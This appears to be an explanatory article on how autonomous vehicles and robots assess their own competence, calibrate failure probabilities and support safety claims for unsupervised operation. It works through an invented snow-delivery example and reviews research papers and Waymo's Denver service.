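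| Invented example | Chance of missing the goal | U | L | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft A | 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Good |
| Aircraft B | 30% | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.81 | Very good |

B misses the goal three times as often but gets the better label, because it beats the goal by a lot when it succeeds and falls short by only a little when it fails. This label may suit someone who values every extra target, but it would be a bad way to judge braking, where stopping ten metres early on one trip doesn't make up for hitting someone on the next.

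In the study, a simulated aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan had 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as possible. The researchers ran 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of 7 m/s.

| Average outcome (standard deviation) | Calm | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to reach the first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

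The average time to the first target hardly changed in the wind, but the spread of times doubled, which an operator who saw only the averages would have missed. Sometimes the wind carried the aircraft to a target early, and sometimes the aircraft reached one only in the last few seconds.

However, the labels can mislead. For the goal of finishing with at least 40% of its battery, the aircraft would report "very good" confidence in calm air and "very bad" confidence in wind. Conlon and colleagues describe both labels as indicating high certainty. But if the battery levels are roughly normally distributed, with the reported averages and spreads, the aircraft would miss the goal in about 30% of missions in calm air and meet it in about 29% of missions in wind.

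The study also didn't check its predictions against separate flights, so it shows that the scores respond to wind but not that they are accurate. Twenty-five simulations are too few to support a claim about rare failures. Even if all 25 succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure would be 11%, and that bound would apply only to simulated flights.

### Reassessing when something surprising happens

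An assessment made before take-off goes out of date if the wind changes. Conlon and colleagues' simulations took about 47 seconds for a 60-second mission, which is too slow to repeat constantly, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air to wait for the results.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* presents a remedy for ground robots. The robot saves its simulated predictions, compares them with its actual position every second, and runs new simulations only if the difference is surprising. It measures surprise by the total probability, under the model, of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. This probability is near 1 for an ordinary observation and near 0 for a very surprising one.

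Suppose the delivery vehicle predicts that it will slow at 2.9 m/s² when it brakes hard, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², but it slows at only 1.9 m/s². The result is two standard deviations below the prediction, which gives an index of about 0.05. With a trigger at 0.1, the vehicle would reassess.

In the simulated trials, a wheeled robot had to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving. It first crossed a patch of ground that halved its speed and then reached a wall, neither of which was in its model. Reassessing at every step would have lowered the robot's confidence at about 20 seconds and cut it to almost nothing at about 40 seconds, when it reached the wall. The researchers tried seven trigger values from 0 to 1 for the event-triggered assessment. Higher values brought its results closer to those of reassessing at every step but used more computing time. Each check for surprise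 took 0.003 seconds, and each reassessment took about 46 seconds.

The index fell when a real robot ran into sandbags or a cardboard box that its model didn't include, and it was significantly higher when the model included the sandbags.

The paper measures accuracy as agreement with the same assessment run more often. The researchers didn't compare the robot's stated confidence with how often it reached its goal. If the simulator understated how much sandbags impede the robot, both assessments would be wrong in the same way, and the measured accuracy would still be high.

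It is hard to choose a trigger that avoids false alarms without missing real errors. The robot uses the most surprising of three position readings. If the readings were independent and the model exactly right, a trigger of 0.05 would go off in 14% of checks, or about once every seven seconds. The researchers avoided some false alarms in simulation by setting a minimum standard deviation for the robot's position in the model. But with a minimum of one metre, a robot one metre out of place would have an index of about 0.32 and would not set off a trigger of 0.25.

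### Familiar and unfamiliar images

*PaRCE* (2024) notes that the usual measures of a neural network's uncertainty often underestimate it for images that differ greatly from the training images. The paper proposes testing how familiar an image is by how well a second network can rebuild it. The second network learns from the same training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

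Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, used this method to steer a simulated vehicle on the moon. Its perception network had learned to recognise terrain such as smooth ground and crater edges, but had never seen astronauts, ladders or buildings. The competency score for an image is

(confidence in the chosen label) × (estimated probability that the image resembles the training data).

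For a single type of terrain, the estimated probability is

1 − Φ((ℓ − 2μ)/σ − z),

where ℓ is the error in rebuilding the image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that error for familiar images of the terrain. Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value, and z sets how much error to tolerate. The full formula averages this over all the terrain types, weighted by how likely the network thinks each one is.

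The estimate drops to one half only when the reconstruction error reaches 2μ + zσ, which is more than twice its usual value if z is positive. Most images of unfamiliar objects scored below 0.3, but familiar images that the network mislabelled scored from 0.3 to 1.0. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore catch most unfamiliar objects but almost none of the network's mistakes on familiar images.

The researchers also scored each region of an image separately, by blanking it out and having a network fill it in. They then compared six controllers on five routes, with ten trials per route. When competency was low, some controllers backed up and turned away. Others considered many possible paths and discarded those that crossed unfamiliar regions.

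| Competency score used | Response | Reached the goal in time | Timed out | Collided at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 38% | 70% |
| Whole image | Turn away | 10% | 90% | 4% |
| Regions | Turn away | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Regions | Choose another path | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Both | Turn away | 88% | 12% | 2% |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 0% | 4% |

Without a competency score, the collision and arrival rates add up to 132%, so at least 32% of trials included a collision even though the vehicle reached the goal. The whole-image score prevented nearly all collisions, but mostly by keeping the vehicle from making progress. The score indicated that something in view was strange but not where it was, so the vehicle kept turning away. With a map of the strange regions, the vehicle could drive around them.

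The last two controllers can't be ranked on safety, because their collision rates of 2% and 4% are only one and two collisions in 50 trials. A 95% interval for two collisions in 50 trials runs from 0.5% to 14%. Some collisions happened because the camera had a narrow view and the vehicle didn't keep track of obstacles once they left it. Errors in the competency scores caused others.

For the delivery vehicle, this method might detect a fallen tree or a carnival float, but it would help little with slippery roads. A street of polished snow may look much like the streets in the training images, and the vehicle may slide through a junction even though the network has correctly labeled the surface "snow".

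### Scenes that were common in training

Engineers can also ask how much practice a system has had. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, developed a measure for software that plans a car's path. They describe each driving scene as a network of lanes, crossings, vehicles and other objects, and look for nine patterns in it, such as entering a roundabout or having a vehicle ahead. They then count how often the same combination of patterns occurred in the training data:

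competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Coverage is the number of matching scenes divided by a target number n, up to a maximum of 1. Complexity is the average of three scores, each from 0 to 1. The first is for the variety of things in the scene, the second for the number of obstacles, and the third for how fast the car is going and how close other road users are. Suppose n is 2,000 and a scene with a complexity of 0.3 has 1,000 matching scenes. Its competence is 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. If the engineers had chosen an n of 1,000, its competence would have been 0.7 with the same software on the same road.

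The researchers trained a planner on driving data from Singapore and tested it on data from Boston. Planning errors were slightly smaller where competence scores were higher, with correlations between −0.087 and −0.103. These correlations are statistically significant but very weak, since a correlation of −0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the errors. The miss rate, the share of planned paths that end more than two metres from the right place, even rose between the lowest competence scores and the middle ones.

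Braat and colleagues suggest two reasons. A planner can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly, as theirs did when it stayed put behind a stationary vehicle. The description may also leave out things that matter. It doesn't include weather or road surface, so a straight road would get the same coverage with or without ice.

They also point out that their formula gives zero competence to a scene of maximum complexity, however often the planner has practised it. The most complex scene in their data was far below that maximum, at about 0.55. Still, the measure is better suited to finding gaps in a training set than to deciding whether a car should keep driving.

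### From a score to a failure probability

Pohland and Tomlin's competency score estimates the probability that the network has labelled an image correctly, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 5% chance of failure. A vehicle can crash on an icy road even if the network labels the road correctly, and mislabelling a rock far from the route does no harm. Braat and colleagues' score isn't the probability of any event, so it doesn't give a chance of failure either.

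Engineers can convert such a score into a failure probability by recording it before each trial and then counting failures. Suppose the delivery team does this for 22,500 stops:

| Familiarity score (invented) | Stops | Slides | Observed failure frequency | One minus the middle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 20,000 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 2,000 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.3 |
| Below 0.5 | 500 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

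The score is useful here because slides are 20 times as common in the lowest band as in the highest. But one minus the score overestimates the probability of a slide by a factor of 75 to 100, and a vehicle that relied on this estimate would never start a trip. On a street where the danger was ice that looked familiar, the estimate could instead be too low.

The estimate for the lowest band is also the least certain. Five slides in 500 stops give a 95% interval of 0.3% to 2.3% for the probability of sliding. Once the vehicle starts avoiding low scores, it will collect hardly any more data there, so nobody will find out if the estimate is wrong or out of date. The team can collect the missing data on a test track or, for perception software, in "shadow mode", where the software runs and records its answers without controlling the vehicle.

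The earlier *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2022) trained a robot to recognise image features that had preceded navigation failures, such as blank walls that caused errors in its depth sensing. The robot then planned routes around them. In a large building, it completed all 20 of its tasks, compared with 16 for a method that learned about each spot only by failing there. In a new simulated environment, it predicted more than 70% of failures and mostly missed those whose causes looked very different from its training examples.

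### Calibration and the Brier score

Predictions are calibrated if failures happen as often as predicted. For example, about a fifth of the stops with a predicted failure probability of 0.2 should end in a slide.

A common measure of such predictions is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Suppose the delivery vehicle makes ten stops on a very slippery test track and predicts 0.2 for five of them and 0.6 for the other five:

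| Predicted probability | What happened | Number of stops | (p − o)² for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No slide | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | Slide | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | No slide | 2 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | Slide | 3 | 0.16 |

The total is 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.72 + 0.48 = 2, so the Brier score is 0.2. The predictions match the frequencies exactly, with one slide in five and three in five. (Ten stops are far too few to establish this in practice.)

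If the vehicle had predicted 0.4 every time, it would still have been perfectly calibrated, since four of the ten stops ended in slides. But it couldn't have told a safer stop from a more dangerous one, and its Brier score would have been worse, at 0.24. If it had instead predicted 0 for the first five stops and 1 for the rest, it would have been badly overconfident, with a score of 0.3. The Brier score therefore improves with both calibration and the ability to tell stops apart.

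The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, works poorly for rare failures. If the vehicle slides in 0.0005 of stops, a model that always predicts a probability of 0.0005 scores 0.00049975. A model that always predicts zero scores almost the same, 0.0005, although it would never cause the vehicle to slow down. Engineers can instead use a logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to what happened. A model that gave a slide zero probability would then get an infinite penalty the first time the vehicle slid.

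The same problem may affect BAE Systems' results. Planer and Sierchio base their fidelity figures on the Brier score but don't explain how they turned it into a percentage. If they subtracted it from one, a model that always predicted success would reach 99% fidelity whenever the true failure rate was 1%.

### Right on average and wrong on snow

A model can pass an overall calibration check by making errors that cancel out. Suppose it predicts a failure probability of 0.002 for every stop of a test period:

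| Invented example | Stops | Predicted slides | Actual slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 9,500 | 19 | 5 |
| Snow | 500 | 1 | 15 |
| All | 10,000 | 20 | 20 |

The prediction is exactly right overall, but on snow the vehicle slides 15 times as often as predicted. With a limit of 0.005, it would keep driving at full speed on snow, even though its true failure probability there is 0.03. A team therefore has to check calibration separately for each condition that matters, and it needs enough failures in each.

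Reuter and colleagues address the same problem for predicted ranges. They ran 33,300 simulations, combining 222 stretches of a German ring road with 15 manoeuvres and 10 states of repair. Their network predicts a range for the vehicle's sideways deviation. They then adjust the range using conformal prediction, which measures how often the true value falls outside it in held-out cases and widens the range until this happens no more often than intended.

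By default, the guarantee holds only on average across all cases. If healthy vehicles made up nine-tenths of the cases, a range meant to contain 90% of deviations could contain 94% for healthy vehicles and only 54% for damaged ones. Reuter and colleagues therefore make the adjustment separately for each group.

This technique needs at least 19 held-out cases from each group to set a limit that a new case in that group will exceed at most 5% of the time. It needs at least 999 to lower that rate to one in 1,000. The guarantee applies only if new cases come from the same mix of conditions within the group, so it doesn't cover kinds of damage that the simulations left out.

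Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night, and update it during operation. Each estimate includes an explicit measure of uncertainty,

u = W / (number of observations + W),

where W is usually 2 for a question with two answers, such as safe or unsafe. A situation with no data has an uncertainty of 1, and after 98 observations it falls to 0.02. They applied the method to software that detects people and vehicles in camera images, and report that it exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure probability concealed.

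When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each observation between the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the road is 70% likely to be snowy and the vehicle slides, 0.7 of a slide counts towards snow and 0.3 towards dry road. This is reasonable when the situations have similar failure rates, but it can badly distort a low rate. With the delivery vehicle's original failure probabilities of 0.0005 per stop on snow and 0.0000025 on dry road, Bayes' rule raises the probability of snow from 70% to 99.8% after a slide. Counting 0.3 of the slide towards dry road would add as many failures as 120,000 dry stops should produce.

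### New conditions

A model is calibrated for the conditions in which the team collected its data. If freezing rain falls for the first time in March, a model calibrated on January's snow will still produce a plausible-looking prediction. The vehicle therefore needs a separate check for whether the model applies to the current conditions.

Image familiarity scores and comparisons of the vehicle's expected and actual motion detect different changes. For example, freezing rain on the camera may make images unfamiliar before the vehicle has to brake, whereas ice under snow may leave the images unchanged and be detected only when the vehicle slows less than expected.

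Because unfamiliar conditions are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 99% of those and 1% of familiar ones. Only 9% of its alarms will be genuine. At ten images a second, it will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row helps, but less than if the errors were independent, since consecutive images are nearly the same and tend to cause the same mistake. Waiting for several alarms also delays the response.

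The vehicle's first response to an alarm should therefore be mild, such as slowing down for a few seconds, because stopping abruptly at every false alarm will cause rear-end collisions. If the alarm persists, the vehicle should stop relying on its failure estimate and follow a fixed rule, such as driving slowly to the nearest safe place to park.

### New software

An update can invalidate the calibration even when it improves the software. Suppose a new perception network recognises more of each scene, so that all stops that used to score between 0.5 and 0.9 now score above 0.9, while the brakes, tyres and streets stay the same. The top band of the earlier table would then contain 22,000 stops and 18 slides, a frequency of 0.0008 instead of 0.0005. A vehicle still using the old table would underestimate its failure probability on every stop in that band.

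Changing the tyres causes the opposite problem. The images and their scores stay the same, while the failure probability in every band changes.

After any such change, the team should treat the old estimates as unproven until it has repeated at least some of the tests. It can run recorded images through new perception software to see how the scores have changed, but it needs to do new stopping tests to check braking.

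Waiting for failures in service is a slow and risky way to find out that a competency model's predictions no longer hold. Suppose the model predicts that a vehicle will slide in 0.0005 of stops on snow, but an update has raised the true rate to 0.005. The team decides to withdraw the update if the vehicle slides at least three times in 1,000 stops on snow. The chance of reaching that threshold is 1.4% if the rate is unchanged and 88% if it has risen to 0.005. The test distinguishes well between the two rates, but it can detect the increase only after the vehicle has slid three times.

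Stopping distances give an earlier warning. If they normally vary by about two metres, the average of 50 stops has a standard error of 0.28 metres. An update that lengthens the average stop by one metre would therefore be evident after 50 stops in similar snow, perhaps before the vehicle had slid past a line.

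## Supporting a claim for unsupervised operation

Once a team has estimated how often its vehicle fails, it still has to persuade a regulator or an insurer that the vehicle can work with nobody watching. "Safe in snow" is too vague for anyone to check. Here is a more specific claim for the delivery vehicle, with invented figures:

> Version 4.2 of the vehicle, on winter tyres, may drive unsupervised at up to 7 m/s on level packed snow in the town centre. When something blocks the road 20 metres ahead, the vehicle fails to stop in time in at most one emergency stop in 1,000. The team has 95% confidence in this limit, which includes stops made after the vehicle leaves these conditions without detecting the change. If the vehicle detects a slope, polished snow or freezing rain, it parks off the road at the nearest suitable place.

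Each part needs its own evidence:

| Part of the claim | Evidence it needs | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A definition of failure and a record of every trial | Testers leave out trials that ended early |
| Conditions | Friction and slope readings from the tests and from the town's streets | The test snow has more grip than the streets |
| Version | Change records, and repeat tests after each change | A software update or a different tyre |
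| Limit and confidence | About 3,000 independent stops without a failure | Most of the stops come from a few days |
| Response on leaving the ODD | Staged exits from the ODD, and tests of parking | The vehicle misses the exit or has nowhere to park |

Tests can show whether the vehicle meets the limit of one in 1,000, but not whether that limit is strict enough. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers usually decide this on behalf of the passengers and pedestrians who bear the risk.

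Guidance from the University of York explains how to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The guidance splits the main claim in two. The system must be safe inside its defined operating context and remain safe if it leaves that context.

For operation inside the context, the team identifies the hazardous scenarios, writes requirements that would prevent them, and shows that the system meets each requirement. Passing the tests is sufficient only if they cover enough of the conditions and the test setting resembles the real one, so the team has to justify both assumptions. For example, 3,000 clean stops on an airfield would not show that the delivery vehicle can stop safely in the town if the snow there is very different.

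Mathematical proof can fill some gaps in testing. For example, engineers might prove that the software never commands more than 7 m/s while its "snow" flag is on. The proof would cover every case in their model of the software, including cases that no tester would think of, but it wouldn't show that the flag comes on whenever there is snow. Hawkins and colleagues advise using such proofs with caution and only alongside testing.

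The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems, but its account of the problem also applies to a delivery vehicle. When a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete or untestable, and that software whose workings nobody can inspect will perform unpredictably in untested scenarios. Among other methods, it recommends York-style safety arguments, monitoring while the system runs, and task-by-task certification.

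The York guidance gives no numbers. It assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, so a team could follow every step and still choose a bad limit. It also covers only work done before deployment. The delivery team would need a separate way to detect that the brakes have worn or that this winter is icier than the last.

### What a safety driver hides

Much of the evidence about a new vehicle comes from tests in which a safety driver tries to prevent failures that the team wants to count. Suppose the driver prevents nine slides in ten and nobody records the interventions. Three thousand stops without a slide then support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure probability of the vehicle and driver together, but the upper bound for the vehicle alone is 1%.

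If the team does record interventions, it has to decide how to interpret them. Say the delivery vehicle makes 10,000 supervised emergency stops on snow. It fails in two, and the driver takes over in 40 others, all of which end safely.

| How the team treats the 40 interventions (invented) | Failures | Estimated failure probability | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are successes | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
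| Six would have ended in failure | 8 | 0.0008 | 0.0014 |
| All are failures | 42 | 0.0042 | 0.0054 |

Only the top row supports the limit of one in 1,000, and that row counts the driver's interventions as successes by the vehicle. The claim holds only if at most two of those 40 interventions prevented a failure.

Counting every intervention as a failure avoids guesswork, but the result may be too pessimistic to use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give an example in their templates for safety arguments, in which a self-driving car has 110 disengagements (occasions when a human took over) in 1.4 million miles. From this record they claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 89 crashes per million miles. Conventional vehicles in the United States have about two. The bound is only slightly above the car's 79 disengagements per million miles, so it seems to count each disengagement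 as a crash. If only one in 40 would have led to a crash, the car would be about as safe as a human driver.

NCC Group, a consultancy, notes that the number of disengagements also depends on how aggressively a company tests, which handovers it calls safety-critical and how much risk it tolerates. A company can lower its count by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, but this makes the tests more dangerous.

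The alternative is to reconstruct what would have happened without the driver:

1. Take the vehicle's speed and its distance from the obstacle at the moment of the takeover.
2. Run the same version of the software on the recorded sensor data to find out when it would have braked.
3. Estimate the friction, if possible from the driver's own braking.
4. Simulate the rest of the stop many times over the plausible range of friction, and count the share of runs that fail.

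Suppose the driver takes over at 7 m/s, 14 metres from the obstacle. If the software was about to brake, the vehicle would have needed a friction coefficient of at least 0.178 to stop in time. Under the friction distribution invented earlier for packed snow (a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05), it would have failed with a probability of 0.0075. If the software would have waited another half second, the probability rises to 0.11. If the driver took over because the snow looked polished, the average for packed snow does not apply. At a friction coefficient of 0.11, the vehicle would certainly have failed.

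A wrong friction value can make the reconstruction wrong by a factor of 100, and drivers intervene most often where friction is unusual. Other road users add uncertainty, because a pedestrian who stepped back when the driver braked might not have done so if the vehicle had kept going. A careful team would report both the reconstructed figure and the count of all interventions, and would hesitate to make a claim that holds only under the reconstruction.

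Even a count of all interventions can make the vehicle seem more competent than it is. A driver who cancels a test because of freezing rain leaves no intervention in the log, and a driver who slows the vehicle at the top of a street makes every later stop on that street easier. Interventions can also cause failures. Hawkins and colleagues warn that an operator who misunderstands what a system is doing may override a safe action and make the situation worse.

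For braking, the team can get the evidence more simply on a closed track with a foam obstacle. Nobody needs to prevent a slide there, so the team can leave the driver out and count the failures directly. It then has to show that the track's snow resembles the town's, which is probably easier than showing what the driver prevented in 40 interventions.

### Missed exits from the ODD

The claim also covers emergency stops that the vehicle makes outside its ODD without having recognised the exit. Suppose 2% of its use would fall outside the ODD, it misses 5% of the exits, and it fails in a fifth of emergency stops out there. Missed exits then add

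0.02 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0002

to the overall failure probability. This is nearly as much as the 0.00023 calculated earlier for emergency stops from 7 m/s on packed snow. One-thousandth of the vehicle's use therefore causes almost half of its failures, and better braking on ordinary packed snow would do nothing about them.

Missed exits also use up a fifth of the limit of one failure in 1,000. The failure probability inside the ODD therefore has to be below about 0.0008, which raises the number of failure-free test stops needed from 2,995 to about 3,700.

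A vehicle can fail to detect that it has left its operating limits because its sensors are slow or noisy, or because it cannot measure the relevant condition at all. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that has a limit on rain intensity but no rain gauge. It uses the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers instead, and treats the switch to rapid wiping as the limit. This is acceptable because rapid wiping begins in rain lighter than the real limit.

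They would have the team examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the vehicle might recognise the boundary too early, too late or not at all, or might keep using an old answer too long. For the delivery vehicle, 59 staged exits without a miss would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it misses at most 5% of exits, provided the staged exits resemble the real ones.

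During a storm in Atlanta in May 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped in deep water on a city street, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. Waymo said that it had protections against flooding, but that the water rose before the National Weather Service had issued any warning. If a fleet had relied on official warnings to recognise floods, every car in it would have failed to detect that it was outside its specified operating conditions.

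### The risk of the safe stop

A vehicle that does recognise an exit needs a safe response. A submersible that sinks below its permitted depth can rise again, but a car can't reverse a change in the weather. It also can't always hand over to a person. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to get an automated car's steering fully under control. At 7 m/s, the delivery vehicle would travel 245 metres in that time. A remote operator would probably need longer, and would be out of practice if handovers were rare.

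The delivery vehicle therefore parks itself. Suppose, as before, that one trip in 1,000 requires an emergency stop. Suppose also that in one of every 10,000 safe stops, another vehicle hits the delivery vehicle while it is parking or parked.

| Invented figures per million trips | Trips | Stops | Expected failures or collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | 980,000 | 980 emergency stops | 0.23 |
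| Exit missed | 1,000 | 1 emergency stop | 0.2 |
| Exit recognised | 19,000 | 19,000 safe stops | 1.9 |

Safe stops account for about four-fifths of the total risk. Each one is much safer than an emergency stop on polished snow, but the vehicle makes a safe stop at every recognised exit and an emergency stop only when something blocks the road. The specimen claim limits only failures per emergency stop, so the team needs a separate limit for safe stops.

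A more sensitive detector could make matters worse. Halving the share of missed exits would prevent 0.1 failures per million trips. If the detector also stopped the vehicle by mistake on 1% of trips inside the ODD, it would cause another 9,800 safe stops and about one more collision. Hawkins and colleagues recommend safety margins and a bias towards early recognition. That is good advice if the vehicle can park off the road, but less so if it stops in a traffic lane. (The comparison also depends on severity, since a slow bump from behind may do less harm than a slide into a pedestrian.)

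Many vehicles may also make safe stops at the same time. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that a power cut in San Francisco in 2025 caused Waymo cars to halt in the middle of streets, and that at least a hundred Baidu taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026. Freezing rain would take the whole delivery fleet out of its ODD within minutes, so a parking place that is adequate for one vehicle may already be full.

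### Letting the system choose its level of autonomy

Supervision can vary in degree. The competence-aware systems of Basich and colleagues choose both an action and one of the four levels of autonomy described earlier for each state they may encounter.

The choice depends on cost. Suppose a slide does $10,000 of harm on average, and a supervisor costs $1 per stop and prevents nine slides in ten. With the delivery vehicle's original failure probabilities, the expected costs are:

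| Invented cost per stop | Dry road | Packed snow |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | $0.025 | $5.00 |
| Supervised | $1.00 | $1.50 |

The vehicle should drive unsupervised on dry roads and under supervision on snow. Supervision becomes worthwhile at a failure probability of about 0.00011 per stop.

That calculation starts from a competency model. Basich and colleagues' system starts from a model of its overseer instead. It has three parts:

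- a model of the task, with the probable result and cost of each action
- a list of the levels of autonomy that the system may use in each situation
- a prediction of how the human will respond, based on past feedback

A planner combines these to find the lowest-cost way to finish the job, including the cost of human help. As the system learns to predict its overseer, it may find that a level outside its permitted list would have a lower cost. It must ask a human before trying that level, a rule the paper calls gated exploration.

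The researchers tested the approach in simulation. At first, the campus delivery robot had to ask for approval or hand over at every door and crosswalk, and could act alone only where there was no obstacle. On a single repeated delivery, its use of the four levels changed like this:

| Delivery number | Human acts | Robot asks first | Robot acts under supervision | Robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
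| 0 | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| 25 | 25% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

After about 275 responses from the simulated human, the system chose the lowest-cost level in almost all the states it could still reach. In a second experiment, with a different delivery each time, it needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to do the same across the whole campus.

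A simulated car also learned to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It could wait for approval before pulling out, but once in the lane it could not safely stop to ask, so it had to rely on a human to override it. Emergency braking on snow is similar because there is no time to wait for a reply. After fewer than 60 responses, the car chose the most efficient level in almost 90% of states, and its best plan was to pass the obstacle entirely unsupervised.

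Sixty responses are enough to learn what an overseer will allow, but far too few to show that an action is safe. Even if all 60 approved the same action in the same state, and every attempt succeeded, the upper bound on its failure probability would be 4.9%. The overseer can also be wrong, for example by approving stops on ice hidden under the snow.

The proof that the system eventually finds the optimal level in every state assumes that the overseer is consistent and that the system keeps encountering every combination of state and action. The second assumption fails for rare conditions. In the single-delivery and driving experiments, about a tenth of states came up too rarely for the system to learn the right level. For a delivery fleet, such states would include polished snow.

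Permission to act alone is also hard to take back, because with nobody there to override the system, it receives no more feedback about that action. If the brakes wear out in February, the system will still act on the permission it was given in December. A team could prevent this by sending a supervisor on a random sample of trips, or by withdrawing permission whenever the measured stopping distances grow.

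### Licences for particular conditions

Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) wrote *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advises the US government. They propose that a separate authority decide whether to license a machine, much as a state licenses drivers. A car licence means that an authority has seen enough evidence for that kind of driving. It doesn't allow its holder to drive a bus or prove that the holder will never crash.

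A machine's licence would specify its missions, its environments and how people will use it. Evidence for granting the licence could include proofs about the software, test results, comparisons with ideal behaviour and the machine's record in similar conditions. Each piece of evidence has to support an explicit claim through a stated argument, as in a safety case.

The authority can widen the licence in stages. The paper's example is a reconnaissance drone that has trouble holding its course in high winds, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat ground, then for heavier winds or obstacles but not both, and only later for general use. The delivery vehicle could likewise progress from dry, level streets to either level snow or dry hills, and then to snowy hills. Snowy hills need their own tests because snow and a slope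 together can be much worse than either alone.

A competence-aware system gains autonomy as its overseer approves its actions, whereas a licensed system gains it only after someone has reviewed evidence about its failures. The two approaches are compatible because Basich and colleagues' list of permitted autonomy levels can include fixed legal limits. A licence could set those limits, and the vehicle could choose the level within them that best meets its planning objective. It might still ask for supervision on a street where it is licensed to drive alone, but it could not choose to drive alone on an unlicensed street.

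The proposal is weakest on how much evidence is enough. Tate and colleagues found that even safety research, the most advanced in the field, offered few practical ways to combine licences for separate modules into one for the whole system. For example, a camera and a set of brakes might each pass their tests but fail together in a snowstorm.

Changing a system's design can invalidate the arguments behind its existing licence, so the developer has to earn the licence again. If the delivery team updated its software every month and repeated all 3,700 stops each time, it would need about 44,000 clean stops a year. In practice, the team would try to avoid some of this repetition by showing that some updates can't affect braking. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues add that a machine that keeps learning is unlikely to perform as it did when first certified, and so needs continuous certification.

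Bloomfield and colleagues suggest releasing updates in phases, starting with limited use. This reduces the damage a bad update can do but puts several versions on the road at once, each with its own evidence. They also point out that keeping the old version can be riskier than updating if the old version has a serious flaw.

The monitor that detects exits from the ODD also needs its own evidence. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787's transponder software. A check for misaligned data packets became part of the routine that handled them, but nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored it during testing. The developers therefore didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took. If the delivery vehicle uses a friction check to decide when to park, the team needs a separate instrument to measure how often that check is wrong.

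### Waymo in Denver

Waymo's robotaxi service in Denver is a current test of such claims because it operates without a driver in a city with snowy winters. Waymo opened the service to the public in September 2026, in an area of about 60 square miles. Two months later, it was still testing its vehicles in snow and other winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The coverage does not report whether Waymo will carry Denver passengers when it snows or suspend the service.

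Waymo has mostly published descriptions of its preparations for snow. It told KUNC, in *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), that its new vehicles can clean snow and ice off their sensors and that it had spent years training them in California's Sierra mountains and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It also told Denver7, in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026), that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet. That is true of software, but failure probabilities measured on Michigan snow apply to Denver only if the snow, slopes and traffic are similar enough.

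*No-mo drivers* (Metzger, 2026) reported in July that Waymo, after ten months in Denver, was weeks away from offering driverless rides there. Its one winter of testing in the city was warm and dry, with people in the driver's seats. The local evidence on snow was therefore thin, and like any supervised record, it does not directly show how the cars would perform without a person ready to intervene.

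The best-known safety figures come from cities where snow is rare. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The study provides good evidence about driving in those cities but almost no evidence about stopping on ice. Scott Moura, a professor at Berkeley, told KUNC that the lower rate of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists was important, but when it came to Denver's bad weather, "we'll see".

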